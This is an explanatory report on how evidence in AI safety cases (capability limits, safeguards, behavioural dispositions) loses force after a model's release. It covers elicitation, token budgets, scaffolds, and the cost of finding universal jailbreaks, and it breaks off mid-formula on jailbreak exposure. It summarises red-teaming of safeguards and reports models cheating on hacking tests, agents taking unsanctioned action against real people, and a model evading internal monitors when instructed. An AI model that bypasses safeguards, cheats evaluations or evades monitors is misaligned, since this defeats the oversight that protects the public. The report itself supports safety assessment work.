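# How evidence about an AI model's capability limits, safeguards and dispositions goes out of date after release

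## What are the three kinds of evidence, and in what sense do they expire?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour to decide whether they are safe enough to release. The testing takes days or weeks, but people then use the model for months or years. During that time, the company updates it, customers connect it to new tools, and outsiders look for ways around its protections. The results from before release can become weaker evidence about the model over this period, some quickly and some hardly at all.

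A company can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides such a case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, for example that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event stays below some figure. The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives, and the scope lists the conditions under which the case holds, including any expiry date. In an illustrative sketch in the paper, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and must write a new case once actual improvement has used up that allowance.

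Engineers worked this way long before AI developers did. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and aviation, carmaking and other industries adopted it later. People in these fields keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service. British defence policy requires project teams to "establish and maintain through-life safety cases" (ASEMS Online, 2023, *Safety Cases*). Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, warned a nuclear industry audience about safety cases that are not kept up to date, which he called decorative "shelf-ware".

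A safety case needs upkeep because people write the first version before anyone has operated the system, so it rests on predictions about how the machine and its operators will behave. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, conclude that this alone makes revision almost inevitable, even if the system and the regulations don't change. In one of their examples, a safety argument assumes that British train drivers heed a warning buzzer in the cab. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on, and the argument fails even though the buzzer works as designed.

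This practice is harder to maintain for AI than for trains. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) acknowledges that auditors and drug regulators also worry about the quality of evidence, but argues that the conditions around the evidence change faster for AI, as systems evolve, users adapt, and models alter the environments they act in. Yet Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment and neglect the rest of a system's life. The criticism fits some published cases better than others, since a few plan for testing that continues as long as the model is in use.

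### Three arguments about one model

Suppose a model answers questions in a chat window and can also work as an agent, running commands and browsing the web without a person approving each step. Its developer worries that it could help someone break into a hospital's network. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several arguments the developer might make in response. An inability argument is that the model could not do this even with every safeguard removed. A control argument is that it cannot do so while the safeguards are in place. A trustworthiness argument is that the model is able to do it but will consistently behave well anyway. Each can serve as a leg of the safety case, meaning a separate line of argument for its conclusion, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

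The inability argument needs **capability-limit evidence**, meaning test results that show the model cannot do the dangerous task, even when it tries or when someone helps it. Testers cannot have a model attack a real hospital, so they use proxy tasks. A common one is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system by discovering and exploiting the system's weaknesses. Goemans and colleagues start from a particular threat, such as a person without technical skills attacking critical infrastructure. They set a pass mark by estimating how people at different skill levels would do on the same exercises, and ask whether the model raises the unskilled person to the next level. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. The ranges lack active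 defenders, so a success there does not prove that the model could beat a well-guarded network. A failure is more informative, because the real task would be harder.

A model may fail a test only because the testers did not try hard enough to elicit the capability. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, further training or more computing power. One such tool is a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it, for instance, memory or a way to split up a long task. The claim "this model cannot break into the network" always means that it cannot do so with the elicitation the testers used.

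The argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability no longer holds once the model plainly has that ability. This has already happened at the frontier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra reached the company's highest level of concern for cyber capability, so the case for releasing it had to rest on other grounds.

One of the three kinds is **safeguard evidence**, test results showing that refusals, filters, account checks and similar measures stop people from getting dangerous help. The filters are often classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full test. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team, people the developer pays to defeat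 the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests each member gets useful answers to and how long it takes, adds time for the accounts that a real attacker would lose to bans, and fits a curve to the results to estimate how many hours of effort an attack would take. The developer must still judge whether that much effort would deter the attackers it has in mind.

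Red teams mainly look for a universal jailbreak, one technique that bypasses the safeguards for most requests in a dangerous field. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule these out completely, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Safeguards can differ even when the underlying model is the same. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for everyone, has classifiers covering cyberattacks, while Claude Mythos 5, for selected defenders, has the cyber safeguards lifted. Tests of the model's capabilities apply to both, but tests of the cyber classifiers apply only to Fable.

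**Disposition evidence**, also called propensity evidence, shows how a model tends to behave when it is able to cause harm. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, which are what it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, which are its tendencies to act one way or another. A test of disposition therefore has to give the model an opportunity to misbehave and observe what it does. In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test equipment. This copy was easier to reach than the real one, but the model had no permission to attack the equipment. A well-behaved model would leave the equipment alone even as it kept failing at its assigned problem. Astra left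 the equipment alone, but OpenAI warns that this does not establish that the model would respect every such boundary elsewhere.

One test run can yield more than one kind of evidence. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any step outside the permitted scope of a hacking task as cheating. Cheating is evidence about the model's disposition, but it can also spoil the evidence about capability, since a model that cheated to get the answer has not shown that it could solve the task within the rules. Sometimes a test produces evidence it was not designed to collect. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns a routine cyber test in July 2026 during which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

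### Change and later discovery

Evidence most obviously expires when the thing tested changes. The imaginary model might get new parameters from further training, or a new tool such as a password manager. Its users may change too. Someone who read every command the agent proposed in January may approve them unread by June, much as the train drivers did with their buzzer. Attackers may also become more numerous or more skilled.

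A developer can guard against some of this by writing the claim narrowly. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) limits the safety claim for a coding agent to one model version with one scaffold and one set of permissions. If any of them changes, the agent may not merge code into the product until it passes the tests again. This rule works only if somebody notices the change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of an agent in commercial use, found that the agent's performance sometimes changed even when the release records showed no new version.

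The other way evidence expires is that somebody finds the original conclusion was wrong, or the reasons for it too weak, even though neither the system nor its surroundings have changed. For example, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that a model would need to match the stealthiest humans to cause such harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges this premise with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital caused enormous losses within an hour, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Both accidents happened before DeepMind published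 its case, and the model was the same before and after the review. The outside reviewers showed that one reason for thinking Gemini safe was weaker than it had looked, but they did not show that Gemini was dangerous.

Simple mistakes also belong in this category. Less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because the original runs had been misconfigured. Those scores mattered little, but the same mistake in a cyber test could support a false claim that a model lacks a capability until someone checked.

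Evidence decays when it supported a true conclusion that later became false. Later discovery is different, because the conclusion was false, or unsupported, from the start. The term "half-life" is therefore misleading for later discovery. A developer can perhaps estimate how fast attackers improve, but errors in tests have no natural rate of discovery, since finding them depends on when someone looks. Despite its title, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) makes the related point that nobody can work out how much force a result has lost from its age in days alone.

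The effect on the safety case is the same. From the day of the discovery, that line of evidence no longer supports the case, and the developer has to restore or replace it. Kelly and McDermid therefore use one procedure for both, which is to trace the claims that depended on the damaged item, decide on a repair, and check whether the repair has damaged anything else.

The developer's next steps still depend on why the evidence failed. If a new tool invalidated it, the danger began when the tool arrived. If the test was faulty, the model may have been dangerous since release, so the developer needs to review what people did with it. Other models that went through the same test are also suspect, and running it again would only repeat the error.

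It can be hard to say whether a claim was false from the start or went out of date. Suppose a researcher invents a prompting method a year after release, and the imaginary model uses it to break into the test network. The ability was in the parameters all along, but the testers could not have used a method that did not exist. If the developer had claimed that no technique would ever draw out the ability, the claim was false from the start, but if it had claimed only that the techniques available at the time would not, the claim was true and has gone out of date. The second wording is more honest, and it lets readers see in advance that the claim can expire.

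### Different clocks

The three kinds of evidence go out of date at different speeds because different events invalidate each one.

Evidence about a model's capability limits depends on elicitation methods and the price of computing. Someone may publish a better scaffold, or cheaper computing may let an attacker run the model on a break-in for far longer than the testers did. The developer controls neither. Because methods spread and are rarely lost, an old claim that the model can't do something mostly gets weaker over time, even if the model doesn't change.

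How quickly evidence about safeguards goes out of date depends on how much effort attackers put into breaking them. Before release, a limited group of testers has had limited time to try, whereas afterwards anyone with an account can. Clymer and colleagues note that a safeguard's effectiveness can change as the pool of adversaries grows, so their red team keeps working after release and monitors black markets and social media for new methods. A safeguard can hold for months and then become useless the same day someone posts a universal jailbreak, though the developer can often repair it. A repair or new test that makes evidence current again is called a renewal, and safeguards may need many over a model's life.

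Disposition evidence can fail without an attacker. Old results may remain informative for a long time if the parameters stay fixed and people keep using the model for the same kind of work. They can become less informative when an update changes the model's habits or the developer deploys it in a new setting. OpenAI tested Astra for a release on September 3, 2026, and by September 29 had built always-on agents on top of it. A model's behavior during a coding task with a clear end is some evidence of how it will behave when it runs continuously, but that inference needs justification.

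An update can affect all three kinds of evidence at once, since further training may change what a model can do, what it refuses and what it tends to do. Otherwise, each kind goes out of date at its own rate, so a single expiry date doesn't suit a whole safety case. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case asked for a justified period of validity and a statement of what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. For evidence that can suddenly become invalid, that statement is probably more useful than an expiry date.

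Evidence can also grow stronger after release. If skilled people with better tools keep failing to get the imaginary model through a network, the original claim that it can't do so has passed a harder test than the developer could run. A safeguard that withstands a long, well-paid public bounty deserves more trust than it did on the first day. Real use can also strengthen evidence about dispositions if somebody monitors it. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool-using work for customers, which produces a record that no simulation could, although the company also found that the model can sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to. A lack of reported failures adds little by itself. As AISI points out, a failure to break something counts as evidence only if there is also an argument that the people trying were able to succeed and had good reason to.

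## Why does evidence that a model cannot do something weaken while the model stays the same?

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. This limit, called the token budget, can hide some of what a model can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a small example. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempted six hacking tasks that AISI thinks would each take a human expert eight hours or more. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them on every attempt but failed at least one attempt at the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

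The same model produced both results, and only the elicitation differed. After release, other people choose the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power.

### Better prompts, tools, scaffolds and training

People can make a finished model more capable without repeating its main training. They might write a better prompt, connect the model to a web browser, or build a scaffold that divides a job among several copies. They might also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, often on examples of the task. Researchers call all of these post-training enhancements. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, but it starts from the model the developer tested. To fine-tune a model, an outsider needs either a fine-tuning service or a copy of the parameters, which nobody can recall once they are public.

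In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed the enhancements known at the time. The original studies had used different tests, so the reviewers compared the enhancements by their **compute-equivalent gain**, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing spent on training to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need an estimated C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′ / C. This assumes that the developer trains both models as efficiently as possible.

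For example, Toolformer was a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's main training.

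The table gives some of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues. The last column shows how many times more computation each use of the model takes with the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language test, less on others | none | 5 to 50 |
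| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
| Generating 100 answers and letting a second model choose | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review estimates that the computing for GPT-4's training cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest techniques, at under 0.01%, would cost less than $5,000. A great many people can therefore afford to improve a frontier model, although only a few companies can afford to train one.

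These figures are old, and they were rough when published. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains are lower bounds, because the only evidence was that an enhanced model had outperformed a particular larger one. A gain on one kind of task also may not carry over to another. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 on tests of instruction following and none on many other language tests. So a gain of 20 on school mathematics doesn't mean that a model has improved at hacking by the same factor.

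The review advised developers to keep a safety buffer by introducing protections while the tested ability is still somewhat below the dangerous level. It was unclear how large the buffer should be, because nobody knew how much several enhancements would achieve together or whether larger models would gain more from them.

Since then, developers have built some of these techniques into the models. Models that reason step by step before answering, without being asked, became common from late 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked the strongest models' scores on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, both with a basic scaffold and with the best scaffold outsiders had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model with a basic scaffold usually scored lower than the previous generation's best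 agent. On this benchmark, a test with a basic scaffold could therefore understate a model's ability by more than a generation of progress.

The gap between the two trends later narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, scores were approaching the top of the benchmark, or scaffold builders hadn't yet caught up with the newest models. Only the first explanation would mean that a developer's test results now stay accurate for longer.

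### More attempts and larger budgets

An attacker can also make more attempts than a tester did. Suppose a model has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking into a test network on each independent attempt. A tester who runs five attempts will probably see five failures, while an attacker who runs sixty has a 95% chance of at least one success. Repetition helps less if the model makes the same mistake each time, and it can't help if the true chance is zero, but five failures are not enough to tell a small chance from none.

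A model can also make several attempts within one run. In AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models up to 999 chances to submit an answer to each task. When a run counted as successful if any of its answers was right, the models did better on all five benchmarks than with their first answers alone. The improvement ranged from 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

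On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 25 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and only 9 without that feedback. Much of ordinary life offers no such feedback, but a hacker often gets it from the attempt itself, because trying a stolen password shows whether it works.

Until late 2025, testers could reasonably use small token budgets. Models tended to lose track of long tasks or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that this was no longer true for hacking tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran older and newer models on their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that helped the models keep track of earlier work once it exceeded the amount of text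 they could process at once.

For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI cautions that it ran enough attempts to show the effect but too few to measure success rates precisely.

AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes four times out of five. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

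The horizon grows because longer tasks need more tokens. According to AISI, agents use thousands of tokens on work that would take a person one minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so if the feared attack is long, a model's failure at that budget is weak evidence that it can't carry out the attack.

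How a tester divides the tokens among sessions also matters. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, ran four agents on fourteen open-ended programming and research problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. They compared each agent's progress with the expected result of starting afresh many times and keeping the best answer. The agents kept improving up to the largest budgets, at first faster than fresh starts would have, but later more slowly. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions gave better results than one long session or ten short ones. A tester who runs a single session to the limit may therefore miss something the agent could have found with the same number of tokens.

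### Cheaper computing

When computing gets cheaper, the same sum of money buys a larger budget. AISI's two horizons allow a rough calculation of what this does to an old test result. Assume that the horizon H grows as a power of the token budget B:

H = 2 hours × (B / 2.5 million)^a

A budget 20 times as large gave a horizon 7 times as long, so the exponent a is ln 7 / ln 20, or about 0.65. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of tokens halves every six months and that a model becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches eight hours. Each halving doubles the number of tokens a fixed sum buys, which multiplies the horizon by 2^0.65, or about 1.57. The two-hour horizon becomes 3.1 hours after six months, 4.9 after a year and 7.7 after eighteen months, so the model becomes dangerous after about eighteen months.

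The price of a single, unchanged model tends to move in jumps when the company decides to change it, rather than halving steadily every six months. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, but left the price of its top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged. If the formula held for these models, a two-hour horizon on Luna would have risen to 5.7 hours on the day of the cut, while one on Sol would have stayed at two hours.

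Market averages are steadier, but they mostly describe a changing set of models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites figures from the spending platform Ramp showing that its American business customers paid 41% less per token in September than at the March peak. The average price nearly halved in six months, but partly because customers switched to cheaper models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 13 months for economy models and every 19 months for mid-tier ones, with no reliable downward trend for flagships. Du sorts models into these tiers partly by price, so a model that becomes much cheaper can drop into a lower tier, which may hide some of the fall.

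The fastest declines are in the price of reaching a given score with the cheapest model that can reach it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that this price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the same range and attributes much of the saving to newer models, which may be smaller or need fewer tokens. Those savings don't make an old model more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the contribution of cheaper hardware at only a factor of about 1.3 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a further factor of about 3 to better algorithms, and part of the fall to economic forces such as competition. Competition can make an unchanged model cheaper, but only some of the better algorithms can, such as those that run a given model faster.

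The next table applies each rate to the example.

| Price trend | Time for the price to halve | Time until the two-hour result reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative assumption | 6 months | about 18 months |
| Any model that reaches a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4 to 5 months | 11 to 16 months |
| Economy models (Du) | 13 months | about 3.4 years |
| Mid-tier models (Du) | 19 months | about 4.8 years |
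| Hardware alone (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 2.6 years | about 8 years |

A steady six-month halving is therefore probably too fast for most unchanged models, though a single price cut can outrun it.

The exponent is also uncertain, because it comes from two points that describe the best models in general, not one particular model. The model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours implies an exponent of 0.60, which moves the crossing to about 20 months. If the horizon grew in direct proportion to the budget, the crossing would come after a year. The 14-hour horizon is longer than any task the models attempted, since the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In the earlier report on the pace of progress, AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token limit the newest models succeed so often that it can't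 calculate a horizon.

The calculation also considers only price. A better scaffold would bring the date forward. So would an attacker who accepts a 10% success rate, because a model can manage longer tasks at that rate than at 80%. However, the test networks have no defenders, so an eight-hour horizon in the laboratory may correspond to a much shorter one against a company with a good security team.

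But the biggest problem with the example is how little money is involved. In AISI's March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about 50 cents, and the roughly 21 million needed to reach the eight-hour line cost about $4. A serious attacker would spend the extra $3.50 rather than wait eighteen months. The delay would be real only if the testers had already spent as much on each attempt as the attacker could afford. If they stopped at 50 cents, their result was already too weak when they published it.

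Falling prices matter more to people who attack on a large scale. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an attempt uses $10 of tokens and one in twenty works, so each success costs $200. That may be more than a criminal expects to make from a small business. If the price of tokens falls by three quarters, each success costs $50, and many more businesses become worth attacking, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

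### Where more computing stops helping

On some tasks, extra tokens barely improve scores. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software problems, from the usual maximum of about 16 million tokens to 30 million, and scores rose by 0.3 percentage points. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million made just as little difference. On AISI's hacking exercises, by contrast, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

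AISI thinks that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. Even in security work, more computing may not always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that it let agents solve more of the offensive tasks in the Cybench benchmark, but brought no meaningful improvement in a defensive benchmark where they had to investigate attacks. If AISI's explanation is right, a test result about a dangerous laboratory procedure, where feedback is slow and unclear, should stay valid longer than one about hacking. The studies so far cover too few fields to be sure.

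However, a plateau in scores can be misleading. HealthBench scores stopped rising as a model kept working in one long run. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten separate runs, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. Someone would still have to recognise the good answer among the ten, which isn't easy without medical training. But a developer who wants to claim that a model has reached its limit should try more than one way of using tokens.

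The same study offers a simple way to judge whether a budget was large enough. It takes the improvement over the last doubling of the budget and converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

If a model's score rose from 20% to 23% over the last doubling of the budget, the slope would be about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget. If the trend continued, an attacker with ten times the budget would reach about 33%. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when the slope is below one point. A developer could publish the slope beside the score to give readers some idea of how much the result depends on the budget. The published slope would not account for a new scaffold that changes it.

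Some models do seem to reach a real limit. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress before it had used its 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. In the study by Liu and colleagues, agents stopped improving within a day on long programming contests, while the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. A task that requires learning over several days may therefore stay beyond an agent, even with a large budget, until a new method or model overcomes the limit.

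A developer therefore has some control over how long its evidence lasts. If it tests with the best scaffolds available, allows many attempts and continues until scores stop rising, outsiders have less left to find. This is harder with newer models because they make better use of large budgets. Testing on a modest budget probably made little difference for 2024 models, but it can miss much of what the newest models can do.

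### Tests that have become too easy

A test can show the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. If the model passes nearly everything, testers learn that it is at least as capable as the test requires, but not how much more capable. Researchers call such a test saturated. A better scaffold or a larger budget can saturate a test for an unchanged model, as nearly happened with GPT-5.5 and AISI's six longest tasks. More often, a test becomes saturated because a new model passes it.

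Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six of those tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps that limit so that models fail often enough for it to compare them with earlier ones. The limit is sensible for following a trend, but failures under it can't support a safety argument, because an attacker could use more tokens.

When a model saturates a test, its developer loses a reason for believing that the model is safe and must find another. The result doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since it may still fail against real defences. Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company wanted to show that the model couldn't automate AI research, which might speed up the development of more dangerous systems. *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that most of its automated tests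 "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling that out.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR, an evaluation non-profit, found serious faults in the survey in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The key question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%, so a person who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was close to zero.

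Five of the 16 at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR didn't think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. It also doubted that people who hadn't spent much time with a model could judge the most it might achieve with better elicitation.

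The three-month period in the question was sensible because it allowed time for people to find better ways to use the model after release, and it put a date on the forecast. But employees had to guess what those improvements would achieve, and a guess of below 50% still leaves a substantial chance of being wrong.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from this kind of automation was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. It relied largely on evidence from after the release. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. The case for the model's limits was therefore stronger in May than in February, although the model was the same and people had had three more months to improve on Anthropic's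 methods.

A lack of reported successes is stronger evidence that a model cannot do something for some abilities than for others. Many companies and scientists would like to automate research, and one that succeeded would have good reason to announce it, or would at least find it hard to hide. The lack of such reports is therefore informative. Criminals who used a model to break into a network would keep quiet, so a lack of reports is much weaker evidence that a model cannot hack.

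METR's agreement covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but not Mythos Preview. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. A model that can't replace human researchers could still speed up AI development enormously by running all the experiments while people choose the direction of the research.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* describes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of the unreleased model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

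## How quickly do safeguards fail after release, and what does a repair restore?

Once a model can do something dangerous, its developer has to rely more heavily on safeguards. People start trying to bypass them on the day of release, and someone usually succeeds. How much protection is left depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse: how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, and how long that jailbreak stays usable.

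Once someone finds a jailbreak and posts it online, others can use it until the developer blocks it, without having to find it themselves. A jailbreak that took an expert a month to find can therefore do more harm than one that took an afternoon, if the developer blocks the easier one within a day but doesn't learn of the harder one for months.

### The work of finding a jailbreak

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but they have become much harder to find in some models. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 40 times as much effort to break the later one's safeguards against requests about biological misuse. Developers defend that field more heavily than most, and AISI found that protection varied hugely with the company,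 the type of request and whether the model had open weights. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute effort. If the earlier model had taken ten minutes to break, the later one would have taken less than seven hours.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to make a model protected by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. The average leaves out everyone who gave up, so a typical attacker would probably need longer. But 50 hours is little more than a working week, and many people can try at once, so the first success may come within days.

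The contest used an earlier set of classifiers than the one Anthropic released. The released classifiers were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat.

The effort needed to break a model's safeguards can fall as well as rise. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's newer defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. In February AISI developed a stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS also cites Anthropic's account of Fable 5's testing, in which AISI got past the safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent work. These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show a trend. They do suggest that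 an estimate of the hours needed to break a safeguard depends on the attack methods available at the time, much as a capability test result depends on the scaffold.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded on an unguarded model and 4.4% succeeded with the first generation of its classifiers. That is a large improvement, but success rates are hard to interpret because an attacker can try thousands of variations and needs only one that works reliably.

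In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured the dollar cost of finding jailbreaks instead. They ran 1,000 random combinations of known techniques against leading models from four companies, and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An experienced red-teamer then built 500 combinations by hand, which raised the totals to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini but still produced none for the other two.

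For those two models, the study can give only a lower bound on the cost. As a simplified example, suppose that 3 in every 1,000 possible combinations work on a model. The chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. So after 1,000 failures, it is fairly safe to conclude that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, and that an attacker drawing at random would need more than about 330 tries on average. The lower bound is the price of those 330 tries. The real cost could be far higher, and it is possible that no combination in the pool works.

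The bound applies only to an attacker who uses the same pool of attacks. Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance and left out methods that adapt to the model's responses. Adaptive methods cost more to run but can work where fixed attacks fail. Someone with a good adaptive method might therefore break Fable 5 for less than the published bound, and AISI's quick success suggests that this could happen in practice.

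The costs for Grok and Gemini are also uncertain. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which took a skilled team to build. But the automatic grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, so the true number of successful jailbreaks may be higher and the true cost lower. The comparison between companies is more reliable than any single dollar figure, and it matters more to an attacker, who can give up on a well-defended model and move to a cheaper target.

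Developers have been somewhat reassured by the idea that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. In Anthropic's contest, the jailbroken answers contained less useful detail than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions. Anthropic thought this was largely because contestants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. In February 2026, the company still counted on degraded answers as an extra layer of protection. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. If that is right, improvements in the models have weakened one reason for trusting their safeguards.

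### How long a jailbreak stays usable

A simple formula combines the rate of discovery with the speed of repair:

share of time exposed = new jailbreaks per day × days each one stays open

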